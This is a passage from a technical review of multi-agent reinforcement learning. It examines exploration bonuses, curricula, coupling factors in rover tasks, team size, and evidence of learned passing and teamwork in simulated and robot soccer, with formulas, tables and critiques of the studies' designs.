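Changing the axis would probably not change the ranking in Wang and colleagues' paper, because their methods and baselines share one PPO set-up and so should use about the same number of steps per update. The choice of axis matters when the algorithms differ. PPO learns from each batch of steps and then discards it, while CMAE keeps old steps and learns from them repeatedly. Part of CMAE's advantage therefore comes from reusing data and part from exploring better. The experiment does not separate the two, but adding the EITI bonus to Q-learning would.

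Steps are the better yardstick for real robots, but in a fast simulator researchers care more about computing time, which neither axis measures.

In the long Push-Box runs, EITI reached a 10% success rate after about 307 million steps and an 80% rate less than a million steps later. Almost all of its training went into finding the behaviour, which it then learned in relatively few steps.

### Novelty for each agent or for the team

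*Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares three versions of QMIX that differ only in their novelty bonus. In the first, called JIM, the agents share a bonus for new combinations of their observations. In the second, each agent gets a bonus for new observations of its own. The third has no bonus.

In the first task, two agents push an object to a landmark in a corner. They receive 100 for delivering it and lose 1 at every step. Agents without a bonus did very poorly. Bonuses for joint and individual novelty worked about equally well, because one agent can push this object alone, so unusual combinations of positions don't particularly help.

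In the second task, the team earns the largest reward, 10 per step, only when both agents stand on red landmarks. Two agents on blue earn 2, two on yellow earn 1, and a single agent on blue or yellow earns 0.5. The smaller rewards lead the agents towards blue, the kind of trap that the climbing game illustrates. Agents found the red landmarks in 2 of 11 runs with individual novelty and in more than half with joint novelty.

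The researchers also tried four agents in a task where a narrow peak of high reward competes with a broad area of low reward. JIM found the peak in 8 of 11 runs, compared with 2 for QMIX without a bonus and none with a bonus for individual novelty. A bonus for individual novelty can thus be worse than no bonus. Each agent soon runs out of positions that are new to it, long before the team has tried most combinations of positions.

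The benefit of joint exploration therefore depends on the task. If a paper reports a gain from joint novelty on a task that one agent can do alone, the gain probably has some other cause.

### Hints about the route, and easier starting points

In *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a language model a description of the task and of the format of its states. For each important intermediate state, the model writes a short program that returns true when the agents have reached it. For Secret Room, it wrote one program for occupying the left switch and one for exploring each of the three small rooms, because its input did not specify which room held the reward.

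During training, the algorithm splits each past episode at the key states the agents reached and rewards the agents for getting closer to the next key state. It measures distance only in the variables the program uses. It also records which key states have followed one another and, after the first success, drops the sequences that did not lead to one.

Qu and colleagues explain the gain with a random walk. A walker starts at 0, steps right with probability $p > 0.5$ and left otherwise, and has to reach $N$. This takes $N/(2p-1)$ steps on average. Now suppose every position on the way is a key state, and that the walker always steps right when it is behind the furthest one reached. The average falls to

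$$\frac{1}{2p-1} + (N-1)\left(\frac{2}{p} - 1\right).$$

With $N = 20$ and $p = 0.55$, that is about 60 steps instead of 200. The model assumes that the walker masters each stretch the first time it completes it, which is not true of real agents.

The measured gains were still large. On Pass, the agents first succeeded after 153,000 steps on average, compared with 2.1 million for CMAE. On Push-Box, they took 159,000 steps and CMAE took 972,000, though CMAE's results varied widely between runs. With the sparse reward, agents with key states won 83% of the battles between three Stalkers and five Zealots, where CMAE and all its baselines had won none. When the researchers deleted half of the key states at random, the win rate dropped to 57%.

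These results are weaker evidence that the agents discovered how to cooperate, because Qu and colleagues' prompt tells the language model to give the agents different roles. Part of the division of labour is therefore in the bonus before training starts. In effect, the model writes a dense reward and the agents learn the plan built into it. The method also worked on a new task that the language model could not have seen, so it does not rely only on memorised solutions to well-known benchmarks.

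A curriculum keeps the 0-or-1 reward and changes the starting point instead. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CCL*, begin with goals very close to the agents. As the agents improve, an evolutionary algorithm produces new tasks by combining and altering old ones, changing each agent's part separately. The aim is to favour tasks that the agents solve about half the time. The published formula,

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|r - 0.5|}},$$

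gives its lowest value at a success rate $r$ of 0.5, so the selection must prefer low values or the formula contains a sign error.

In Push-Ball, two agents have to move two balls to two landmarks. Agents trained with the curriculum succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for agents trained only on the full task with the same learning algorithm, MAPPO, a version of PPO with decentralised policies and a central critic. An earlier curriculum method, VACL, reached 90%, so most of the gain comes from having a good curriculum rather than from this particular one. Lin and colleagues averaged each result over only three runs. They do not say that a ball is too heavy for one agent to push, so the task may test whether the agents divide the balls between them.

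A curriculum should suit Push-Box. The easiest version would place the box one cell from the wall, so that a single joint push would earn the reward. The Q-learning agents made joint pushes by accident, so they would probably solve this version and could then move on to versions where the box starts further from the wall.

### Reaching a goal without an exploration bonus

The method of Nimonkar and colleagues, which taught robots with a separate agent for each limb to walk, needs neither a bonus nor easier starting points. In their StarCraft experiments, the agents get a single goal, a total enemy health of zero. One network, $\phi$, turns an agent's observation $o$ and action $a$ into a list of numbers. A second, $\psi$, does the same for a goal $g$. The value of the action is

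$$f(o, a, g) = -\lVert \phi(o, a) - \psi(g) \rVert.$$

Training makes the two lists more similar when the team later reached $g$ in the same episode, and less similar for goals drawn at random. Each agent then picks the actions that score highest for the goal of zero enemy health. All agents share the same networks, but each acts on its own observations.

The win rates below are the highest reached during training, averaged over five runs with a 0-or-1 reward. They are not directly comparable with those of CMAE because the researchers used SMAX, a faster re-implementation of the StarCraft battles. IPPO is PPO without MAPPO's central critic.

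| Battle | Goal-reaching agents | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines against three | 94% | 36% | 0% |
| Eight marines against eight | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Two Stalkers and three Zealots against the same | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Six Hydralisks against eight Zealots | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | 95% | 0% | 0% |

Two methods designed for sparse rewards, MASER and LAGMA, won at most 1% of the battles between mixed teams of Stalkers and Zealots. In the original papers on these methods, the "sparse" reward also included a bonus for each enemy killed and a penalty for losses in the team. A method that does well with one sparse reward can therefore fail with another.

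MAPPO still never won the mixed battle when Nimonkar and colleagues added random exploration through noisy actions, noisy network weights and a bonus for unpredictable actions. Learning from failed episodes was not enough either. After 8 million steps, the goal-reaching agents won 82% of these battles. Agents trained only to imitate the past actions that had led to whatever outcome they reached won 38%, and a version with one network in place of $\phi$ and $\psi$ won 31%.

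Nimonkar and colleagues conclude that exploration emerges from the learning rule. They describe agents in one battle that first fled, then stood still and shot at the approaching enemy, and tried several tactics within 2 million steps, before any win. However, in their separate comparison on the same battle, the agents already won 8% of the time after 1 million steps, so wins may have come early enough in some runs to guide the later tactics.

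The result contradicts the general claim that coordination requires its own exploration mechanism. MAPPO is a second counterexample. On SMACv2, a version of the battles with random starting positions and unit types, it learned from the 0-or-1 reward without any bonus, and in the five-agent battles it ended up performing better on average than the goal-reaching agents. The researchers suspect that the randomness of the battles makes the agents explore.

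These results don't rule out a narrower claim about tasks in which nothing changes until the agents act together. In StarCraft, one marine can reduce the enemy's total health without help, so failed battles end at many different health levels, and the network can learn which actions lead towards lower ones. The agents did even better when Nimonkar and colleagues used the whole observation as the goal instead of the health total, so the result doesn't depend on the designer choosing the right number. But the full observation still includes the enemies' health, which one agent can change alone.

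Push-Box and the heavy bar would be harder tests, because one agent alone makes no progress for the network to learn from. The dense Push-Box results suggest that the agents would sometimes push the box together by chance within 3 million steps, and each joint push would give the network an example of a moved box. If goal-reaching agents then solved the sparse version as quickly as CMAE, even the narrower claim would be in doubt.

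## Experiments with three or more agents

A designer can scale up a joint task by adding agents or by raising the number that must act together. If the team is larger than that number, some agents are spare. Most studies with larger teams change both numbers at once, and often the map or the goal as well, so a drop in the success rate can have several causes.

### From two ants to three

Chitnis and colleagues also tried their bonus, which pays agents for effects that models of solo behaviour fail to predict, on three-agent versions of ant push and soccer. They added a third solo model, $f^C$, and chained all three:

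$$f^{composed}(s, a) = f^C(f^B(f^A(s^{env}, s^A, a^A),\, s^B, a^B),\, s^C, a^C).$$

The chain predicts what would happen if A acted first, then B, then C, and the order can matter. If A's push would move the block out of C's reach, C can affect the block only by acting before A. Three agents have six possible orders, so the researchers also tried averaging the predictions from all six, which made little difference. With more agents, averaging soon takes much more computation, because four agents have 24 orders and five have 120.

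In both tasks, random actions almost never succeeded. The task reward alone had worked fairly well with two agents given enough steps, but it did not with three, as expected, since each extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions to try. The bonus still helped on average over five runs.

In ant push, though, the goal regions changed along with the team size, and some of the extra difficulty may come from the new regions, which were harder and chosen by hand. Running three ants on the original regions and two ants on the harder ones would separate the two causes. The two-ant run would also show whether the harder regions need a third ant. The soccer comparison is easier to interpret because the main change was that three players, instead of two, had to possess the ball at some point.

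The bonus also rewards cooperation between only two of the three ants. If ants A and B push the block together while C wanders off, the chained prediction is still wrong, so the team earns a bonus. This probably helps in ant push, because two ants moving a block is a useful step towards three ants moving it. A version of Push-Box that needed three agents would offer no such step. Two agents pushing the box would not move it, so the solo models would correctly predict no movement and the bonus would be zero until all three pushed together.

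### Rovers that must reach one point together

Aydeniz and colleagues tested a harder case of this kind, a single-point rover task with coupling factors from 3 to 6 and no spare rovers. The team receives its reward of 1 only if every rover observes the point at the same time. They trained every team with MAPPO and averaged the results over ten runs.

The experiments compared two main bonuses. The first rewards each rover for individual novelty with $\log(d+1)$, where $d$ is the distance from its current observation to its $k$-th nearest earlier observation in the same episode.

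The second is the counterfactual conditional likelihood reward, which is meant to credit each rover for its own contribution to the team's exploration. The algorithm computes it for each rover at each step as follows.

1. A fixed network with random weights compresses every rover's observation into four numbers. Put side by side, these form the team's joint observation, which has 12 numbers for three rovers and 24 for six.
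2. The algorithm makes a second version of the joint observation, in which this rover's four numbers are those from the previous step, as if it had done nothing.
3. It finds the distance from each version to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the stored joint observations, and uses the larger distance as a common radius.
4. It counts how many of this rover's own past observations lie within that radius of its real observation, $n_{act}$, and of its idle one, $n_{cf}$.
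5. It computes $\psi(n_{act}+1) - \psi(n_{cf}+1)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.
6. It reverses the sign, applies the function $\ln(1+e^x)$ to make the result positive, and caps it at 5.

If a rover moves from a place with 9 of its past observations within the radius to a place with 3, step 5 gives about −1.0 and the bonus is 1.31. A rover moving the other way gets 0.31, and one whose observation has not changed gets $\ln 2$, or 0.69, at every time step. The teammates' observations affect the bonus only through the radius in step 3, so it would be useful to know how well the method does without them.

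Rovers rewarded for individual novelty never learned to observe the point, while those with the counterfactual reward reached high team rewards at all four coupling factors. Maps of the rovers' movements in a team of five show that those rewarded for novelty clustered in the same regions and revisited them. Those with the counterfactual reward spread out and moved towards the point.

The researchers also tried mixing the two rewards. When individual novelty alone did moderately well, the best mixture gave it a weight of 0.5. When individual novelty alone failed, its best weight was 0.1, the lowest they tried.

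The comparison is complicated because, in the rover tasks, the researchers multiply the bonus by the point's value when a rover comes within observing distance. If this makes the bonus larger there than elsewhere, it works partly as a dense reward for arriving, and a rover that arrives alone learns that the place matters long before the team scores. The formulas include this multiplier for the counterfactual reward and the mixture, but not explicitly for individual novelty. The study also has no run with the team reward alone, so it shows that one bonus beats another but not how hard the task is without a bonus.

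The series also does not show what changes between two agents and three, because it begins at three. Larger teams may need a different method. Aydeniz and colleagues expect the reward to become less accurate as teams grow, because estimates based on nearest neighbours get worse in spaces with many dimensions. For a team of ten, the joint observation has 40 dimensions.

### Rover studies that include pairs

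Older studies of the same domain do include a coupling factor of 2. Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues (2019) tested every factor from 1 to 7 in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination*. For a factor of $n$, they used $2n$ rovers and four points, and scored a team by the share of points it had observed by the end of the episode. They ran each method five times.

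MERL keeps a population of ten teams, and those with the highest team reward survive and produce altered copies. An ordinary learning algorithm also trains each rover on its own dense reward, the negative distance to the nearest point. MERL regularly copies the resulting team into the population, so that evolution can select among teams whose rovers can already drive to a point.

MERL beat all the other methods at every coupling factor. The other methods included evolution without the dense reward and MADDPG, which trains a separate policy for each agent with a critic that sees all the agents. According to the paper, the baselines "degrade quickly beyond a coupling of 2". This is the closest the rover literature comes to direct evidence that going from a coupling of two to three is hard. But the result concerns algorithms from 2019, and MERL itself learned at factors up to 7.

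Khadka and colleagues attribute the decline entirely to coordination, because a higher coupling factor leaves the state space, perception and navigation unchanged. Their reasoning is fair for each rover's own sensors but not for the team, because the team also grew from four rovers to six when the factor rose from 2 to 3. This enlarged the joint state and added learners to coordinate.

*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* covers factors 1 to 4, again with five runs each. Its method replaces the reward at each step with the episode's total reward, scaled to between 0 and 1, so every step in a good episode counts as good. Teams trained this way learned faster and gathered data from more points than teams trained with the same algorithm on the original reward. However, the numbers of rovers and points varied as well as the factor, and a lone rover at a point earned a small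 reward, so differences between the curves for factors 2 and 3 could come from any of these.

Some recent experiments still use tasks that require pairs. In one of the two experiments in *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems*, one rover is enough for the nearby points, worth 1 each, while the distant points need two rovers and are worth 3. The experiment tests whether an evolutionary search finds better trade-offs between early and late rewards. No point needs three rovers, so the experiment can't compare tasks that require pairs with tasks that require trios.

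### Raising the requirement with a fixed team

The simplest way to measure the effect of the coupling factor is to change only that factor and keep the team and map the same. *D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer, 2016) did this with 12 rovers and 10 points, but only for factors of 3 and 6. It also introduced a reward that gives a rover credit before its partners arrive.

It starts from an older idea, the difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without this rover. In a tightly coupled task, this is usually zero. One rover alone at a point that needs three makes no difference to the score. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019), in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, describe how D++ gets around the problem. The algorithm adds $n$ imagined copies of the rover and pays it

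$$D^{++}(i, n) = \frac{G(z \text{ with } n \text{ copies of } i) - G(z)}{n},$$

where $G$ is the team's score and $z$ is what the team actually did. It increases $n$ until the reward stops being zero.

In a simplified example where distance doesn't affect the score, a point is worth 6 and needs three rovers. A lone rover needs two imagined copies of itself as partners, so it receives 6/2 = 3. With one real partner present, it needs only one copy and receives 6. When all three rovers are there, the copies add nothing, and the algorithm gives the difference reward, which is also 6. The reward therefore rises as soon as a rover reaches the point and again when a partner joins it.

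D++ performed better than both the team reward and the difference reward, and the researchers reported that tighter coupling made learning harder with those two. However, D++ removes the search problem that a 0-or-1 reward creates before training starts, rather than solving it. The algorithm must know the scoring rule to compute scores for situations that never happened. Imagined copies of a rover are also poor partners when a point needs different kinds of rover, so Dixit and colleagues had the algorithm learn which kinds to imagine. In a team with several types, this performed over 40% better than choosing the imagined partners at random.

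In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer (2019) kept 30 rovers and 8 points throughout training and raised the factor in stages. The factor was 1 for the first 250 generations of evolution, 2 for the next 250, then 3, 4 and 5 for 500 each, and 6 for the rest of the run. A second curriculum kept the factor at 6 and enlarged the map in five stages, from a size of 10 to 50. The table gives the final scores on the full task, averaged over 50 trials. A score is the sum of the points' values, each divided by a rover's distance from the point, so it is not a success rate.

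| Training | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full task from the start | 0 | 0 |
| Coupling factor raised in stages | 9 | 14 |
| Map enlarged in stages | 10 | 14 |

Rovers that trained on the full task from the start never scored, even though there were 30 of them and each point needed only six. The two curricula worked about equally well. One enlarged the map during training but always required six rovers, and the other started with a lower requirement. The obstacle therefore seems to be that six untrained rovers are unlikely to be in the same place at the same time. A smaller map or a lower requirement makes it more likely that enough rovers will meet by chance.

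### What spare agents change

Spare agents can make a joint task much easier. Suppose a task requires three rovers to be at a certain point at once, and each rover is there 10% of the time, independently of the others. A team of three is there together 0.1% of the time. A team of six has at least three rovers there 1.6% of the time, so it is 16 times as likely to succeed. If the task requires five rovers, a team of ten is about 160 times as likely to succeed as a team of five.

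Khadka and colleagues rely on this when they use twice as many rovers as needed. They explain that rovers that had learned to drive to a nearby point were more likely to meet there by accident, and that evolution could then select the teams in which they did. The next table shows the chance that some point gets enough rovers if each rover picks one of the four points at random.

| Rovers needed | Chance with exactly that many rovers | Chance with twice as many |
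|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 91% |
| 3 | 6% | 65% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 31% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 22% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 15% |

Spare rovers considerably slow the decline caused by a higher requirement, but they do not prevent it. A method that learns at a factor of 7 with 14 rovers may be solving an easier search problem than one that learns at a factor of 4 with four rovers.

Aydeniz and colleagues' teams of 6, 8 and 10 rovers, which have two points to observe, are also twice the size needed to observe one point. Once every rover has reached a point, at least half the team must be at the same one, so the rovers can score without agreeing on where to meet. They need to agree only if they are to observe both points, which requires an even split. If each of six rovers picks a point at random, they split evenly 31% of the time.

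Individual novelty, which had failed in the runs with one point, now gave moderate results, though the counterfactual reward was still better at all three factors. Aydeniz and colleagues note that two points give the team more opportunities to score. But the team also doubled in size, and their experiments do not separate the effect of the second point from that of the extra rovers. Runs with six rovers and one point, or three rovers and two points, would separate the two effects.

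As with the four agents on Large-island, success with spare rovers does not show that all of them cooperated. Khadka and colleagues' example at a factor of 3 is more convincing because it shows where the rovers went. Six rovers split into two groups of three at the start, headed for different points, and observed three of the four points.

### One carrying task with 3 to 20 robots

Sayed, Burgard and Kaiser (2026), in *Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects Using Multi-Agent*, tested the same task with teams of 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 robots. The robots have to drive underneath an object of irregular shape and uneven weight and arrange themselves so that they would share its load evenly, but they do not lift it. An attempt succeeds when every robot is under the object and the load is even enough, so the whole team must be in place even when three robots could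 hold the object up.

The robots earn dense rewards for approaching the object, being underneath it and sharing the load, as well as 5 for success. The researchers trained them with MAPPO and report that it reliably produces balanced formations across team sizes. The study therefore shows that the approach can handle 20 robots when intermediate steps are rewarded, but not whether robots can learn to succeed together from a 0-or-1 reward.

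Nor can anyone read the effect of team size directly from the success rates, because the test for "even enough" depends on the number of robots. Let $\hat L$ be the list of shares of the load that the $n$ robots carry, which add up to 1. The evenness score is

$$S = 2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert \hat L \rVert}\right)^{10},$$

which equals 2 when all the shares are equal. The researchers choose the threshold by fixing the largest acceptable gap $d$ between the most and least loaded robot, and taking the worst case, in which one robot carries more than the rest and the others share equally. Substituting that case into the formula gives

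$$\tau = \frac{2}{\left(1 + (n-1)\,d^2\right)^5}.$$

The published thresholds fall from 1.60 for three robots to 0.34 for twenty, and all five match $d = 0.15$. Because this gap stays fixed, the test becomes looser relative to a fair share as the team grows. With three robots, one can carry 43% of the weight and the others 28% each. With twenty, one can carry 19% and the others about 4% each, so it can bear four and a half times as much as any teammate.

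Three robots are also a special case mechanically, because if they are not in a line, their positions alone determine how the weight divides between them. A larger team can divide the load in many ways and keep the object balanced, so it has more ways to succeed. But the task also becomes harder in another way, because more robots have to fit under the object without colliding. The researchers cut the robots' radius from 0.05 to 0.02 for teams of ten or more to make room, and they used a bigger policy network for the two largest teams.

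### A different task for each team size

Some benchmarks cover several team sizes by using a separate task for each. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called MARS-Bench, in which simulated mobile robots see only through their own cameras and learn from a sparse reward. In Pass Gate, two robots go through a doorway without colliding. In Herd Sheep, three robots drive sheep from one room to another, and in Collect Ball, four robots pick up all the red balls in a room. In the researchers' own method, a large AI model judges which of two robots is contributing more, and its answers are turned into an extra reward. Robots trained this way succeeded 52% of the time in the two-robot task, 68% in the three-robot task and 46% in the four-robot task.

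The results are better with three robots than with two, and worse with four than with three, but these differences can't be attributed to team size alone because each task requires a different kind of teamwork. The robots in Pass Gate mainly have to stay out of each other's way, and could do so by going through one at a time. The sheep react to the robots, so where one robot stands affects what the others can do. Collecting balls mostly requires dividing up the work, and the description doesn't specify that a ball needs two robots. The benchmark does show how one method handles these three kinds of teamwork.

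The number of robots can also change during an episode. Each robot starts with a random battery charge and uses it up by acting. When the battery is empty, the robot disappears and returns with a full charge after a random delay. A four-robot episode may therefore include stretches with three robots or fewer, so the benchmark is a good test of coping with dropouts but a poor test of cooperation among four robots.

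The same problem affects the paper's explanation of the results for one baseline, SQDDPG, which estimates each agent's contribution by considering the different orders in which the agents could have joined the team. SQDDPG did better on Pass Gate than on the two tasks with more robots, and the researchers suggest that its estimates get worse as the team grows. That is plausible, because the number of orders rises from 2 to 6 to 24 as the team grows from two to three to four robots, but the tasks differed as well as the team sizes. Training SQDDPG to collect the same balls with two, three and four robots would test the explanation.

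## Observing teamwork in simulated soccer

In ordinary soccer, a player can get the ball, dribble up the pitch and score alone, so winning a match does not show that the players worked together. To find out whether they did, researchers have to look at where the players run, who kicks to whom, and whether a player would have acted differently if its teammate had been somewhere else.

### Two against two, with evolving rewards

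In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Liu, Lever and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained teams of two in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They are not the Liu and colleagues who developed CMAE. Each player is a sphere with a box for a head and two fixed arms. It can drive forwards or backwards, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning hard so that an arm strikes the ball. Players pass through one another, so they cannot foul or block. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

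The researchers used population-based training, which improves many agents side by side:

1. They started 32 agents, each with its own networks and its own settings, such as its learning rate and the weight of each reward.
2. For every match, the algorithm drew four agents at random, so teammates and opponents kept changing. Each agent learned only from its own experience, with no central critic.
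3. Each result changed the agents' Elo ratings, a measure of strength borrowed from chess. An agent rated $r_i$ should beat one rated $r_j$ with probability $1/(1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400})$.
4. From time to time, the algorithm compared an agent with another one. If the agent's expected win rate was below 47%, which means a rating about 21 points lower, it copied the stronger agent's networks and, on average, half of its settings. Some settings then changed at random.

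The agents received four rewards: for scoring, for conceding (a penalty), for their own speed towards the ball, and for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. The last two are dense rewards, and neither depends on the teammate. Taken alone, the third would send both players charging at the ball. Each reward $r_j$ had its own weight $\alpha_j$ and discount factor $\gamma_j$, so an agent maximised the expected value of

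$$\sum_j \alpha_j \sum_t \gamma_j^t \, r_j(t).$$

A separate discount factor for each reward lets an agent give weight to a goal far in the future while counting its speed towards the ball only over the next moment. The players act every 0.05 seconds, so a discount factor of 0.99 halves the value of a reward 3.4 seconds away.

Evolution selected agents for winning matches, so it could reduce the weight on a dense reward that had stopped helping. The weight on running to the ball soon fell, and the agents came to plan further ahead for goals. The penalty for conceding goals shrank towards zero early in training and grew again late, as agents that could already score learned to defend.

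### When the players began to pass

At first the players ran at the ball as fast as they could, and they spent less and less time at least 5 metres apart. Later they spread out again.

Liu and colleagues counted a pass whenever two teammates kicked the ball one after the other, and an interception whenever an opponent had the next kick. By this count, passing did not increase during training. But passes of more than 10 metres became far more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over that distance. These long passes are better evidence of teamwork, because a short "pass" may be two teammates scrambling for the same ball.

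The researchers used counterfactual policy divergence to measure how much a player depended on its teammate. They replaced one part of the player's observation, such as the teammate's position, with ten other possible values and measured how much the player's action probabilities changed. They measured the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions. The ball's position had the most influence throughout training. The influence of the other players' positions began to rise after about 5 billion training steps, and the teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's. A high score for the teammate's position shows that a player pays attention to its teammate, but not necessarily that it cooperates, since a player that watches its teammate only to keep out of its way would also score highly.

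A staged situation tested passing more directly. One player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it in the centre, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. The researchers counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds of 100 attempts. After 5 billion steps, there were 0 passes and 100 interceptions in one arrangement, and 31 passes and 90 interceptions in the other. After 80 billion steps, there were 76 passes and 24 interceptions in the first arrangement, and 56 passes and 27 interceptions in the second.

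Liu and colleagues describe the early player as always trying to dribble, wherever its teammate stood, so its 31 passes are a rough estimate of how many can happen by accident. The later counts are well above that, and together with the long passes they are good evidence that the players had learned to use each other.

Match results would have been a poor substitute for these measures, because how good a team looks depends on which team it plays. The researchers picked three strong but different teams as test opponents, and these formed a cycle. Team B won only 40% of its matches against A, C won 29% against B, and A won 35% against C, with the rest drawn or lost.

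### Google Research Football: winning with one key player

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator modelled on football video games, with up to 11 players a side. Each player has 19 actions, including a short, a long and a high pass, so a player can pass by choosing one action instead of having to aim a spin. By default, the learner controls only one player at a time, and a scripted program moves its teammates.

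In one experiment, the researchers varied how many players the learned policy controlled. Three attackers faced one defender and a goalkeeper, and the best possible average score was 1.

| Players controlled | Score after 5 million steps | Score after 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Controlling more players slowed early learning but raised the final score. The gain from two players to three is small compared with the variation between runs, which was 0.17 for two players. The first row is not a solo baseline, because the scripted teammates were still on the pitch.

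Kurach and colleagues also offer two rewards. SCORING gives 1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one. CHECKPOINT adds 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each of ten zones leading towards the opponents' goal. After 500 million training steps against the hardest scripted opponent, the algorithm IMPALA had an average goal difference of −0.47 with SCORING and 3.15 with CHECKPOINT. The gain was much smaller for the algorithm Ape-X DQN, which went from 0.27 to 1.20.

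In *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had a learning algorithm control every player except the goalkeeper. Training with a dense reward worked better than training with a sparse one in all six of their practice scenarios. In full games with the dense reward, five algorithms, including IPPO and MAPPO, won 95% to 99% of five-a-side matches and 45% to 60% of eleven-a-side matches against the scripted opponent, while QMIX won none.

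The winning teams had hardly learned to pass. All the algorithms learned much the same attack, in which one key player dribbled through a weak point and shot while its teammates drew defenders away. Song and colleagues wanted to see more passing. A team can therefore win 99% of its games with very little of what most people would call teamwork.

The defence was more cooperative. Defenders often moved forward together to catch attackers offside, although nobody wrote a reward for it. This trap is one of the few moves in free soccer that needs several players at once, because it fails if one defender stays behind.

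### Humanoid players and a wider set of measures

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) repeats the two-against-two game with humanoid players, whose 56 joint movements make them far harder to control. The players first learned to move by imitating 1 hour and 45 minutes of recorded human movement. They then practised four drills alone: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. After that, populations of 16 agents played matches for 80 billion steps over six weeks. The dense rewards were again for speed towards the ball and for the ball's speed towards the goal.

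The researchers measured division of labour as the share of time in which exactly one of the two teammates was within 2 metres of the ball. They counted a pass only if it travelled at least 5 metres, and they repeated the earlier test of how much each object influenced a player. They staged a situation to measure how often the player with the ball kicked it to the side where its teammate stood. They also used a correlation to check whether a player's own estimate of its chance of scoring rose when the ball went towards the teammate.

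| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Falling | Above 0.85 |
| Share of touches that are passes | Lower | 6% |
| Share of passes over 10 metres | Lower | About 40% |
| Influence of the ball compared with the teammate | 40 times as large | Less than 5 times as large |
| Kicks to the teammate's side | Below 50% | 60% |
| Correlation of expected scoring with a ball to the teammate | Negative | 0.2 to 0.4 |

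The players again learned individual skills before teamwork. For about the first 24 hours of training, or 1.5 billion steps, they learned to run, get up and win the ball, and both teammates crowded around it. Then they began to divide the work, and the player without the ball often ran upfield before the pass.

The kicks in the staged situation are the weakest evidence. A player choosing a side at random would be right about half the time, so 60% is a modest improvement. Each team also consisted of two copies of the same agent, whereas the 2019 players had randomly drawn teammates. Copies are suited to each other's habits from the start, so the humanoids' coordination is weaker evidence of how they would play with an unfamiliar teammate.

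### Robot teams in 2025 and 2026

In *MARLadona*, Li, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024) trained teams of up to three agents in a physics simulator where each agent controls its speed, turning and kicks. They counted successful passes, time in possession and lost balls. In three-a-side games, the agents won 66.8% of matches against HELIOS, a scripted team with six world titles in a RoboCup simulation league. HELIOS played in the researchers' simulator, which imitated its usual one as closely as they could, so some of the margin may come from differences between the two simulators.

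In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved learned team play onto real four-legged robots. Two attackers faced one defender on a field of 10 by 8 metres. Five times a second, each robot chose a skill, such as walking, dribbling or kicking, and a direction, using its own sensors and the positions the other robots broadcast. In training, attackers and defenders took turns learning, each against a pool of the other side's past versions.

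The evidence of cooperation is mostly descriptions of plays. Attackers passed or ran alone depending on how the defender reacted. In one late strategy, an attacker blocked the defender's path so that its partner could bring the ball up and pass to it. On the real field, two robots passed and scored against a defender that only walked towards the ball. In simulation, the attackers beat such a defender in 89.2% of games from the starting positions used in training. They won 81.9% when the defender started elsewhere and 68.9% when the attackers started elsewhere, so part of their teamwork depended on the starting positions they had trained with.

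As Su and colleagues stress, they gave no explicit reward for coordination, but two of their rewards come close. Only the teammate nearest the ball earned the reward for approaching it, which builds in some division of labour. Every robot on a team also received a penalty while an opponent was near the ball, and a pass is a good way to get the ball away from an opponent.

Taourirte and Mia (2025) trained robot soccer teams in the Webots simulator and report 92.3% passing accuracy in four-a-side games. Passing accuracy usually means the share of attempted passes that reach a teammate, so it can be high even for a team that seldom passes.

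People still design much of the teamwork for real humanoid robots. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that won several competitions in the middle division of the 2026 Humanoid Soccer League, with three or five robots a side, and also played demonstration matches with eleven. The team's designers based its behaviour architecture on ideas from RoboCup leagues that have long played with eleven. *SkillX* (2026) trains several soccer skills in one policy but tests them on single robots, and leaves teammates and opponents to future work.

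### Sparse rewards or a sparse task

*Generative World Models of Tasks* (Hill, 2025) argues that team soccer is hard to learn because of "task sparsity", meaning that almost none of the possible sequences of play contain all the steps of a successful attack in the right order. In a three-a-side attack, one agent has to win the ball, perhaps beat a defender, and pass to a teammate who is moving into space. The teammate then has to receive the ball, turn and shoot. If any step fails, the attack fails. Hill considers "sparse reward" the wrong name for this problem.

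If an untrained team completes each of four steps (win the ball, pass, receive, shoot) one time in ten, it completes the whole chain once in 10,000 attempts. A team that was rewarded after each step, and mastered a step as soon as it had succeeded once, would need about 40 attempts. Hill therefore wants environments that reward each subtask, using a list written by a language model, and then phase out those rewards as the agents improve. Hill thinks a reward for moving the ball closer to the goal would not be enough, because it does not teach passing or making space.

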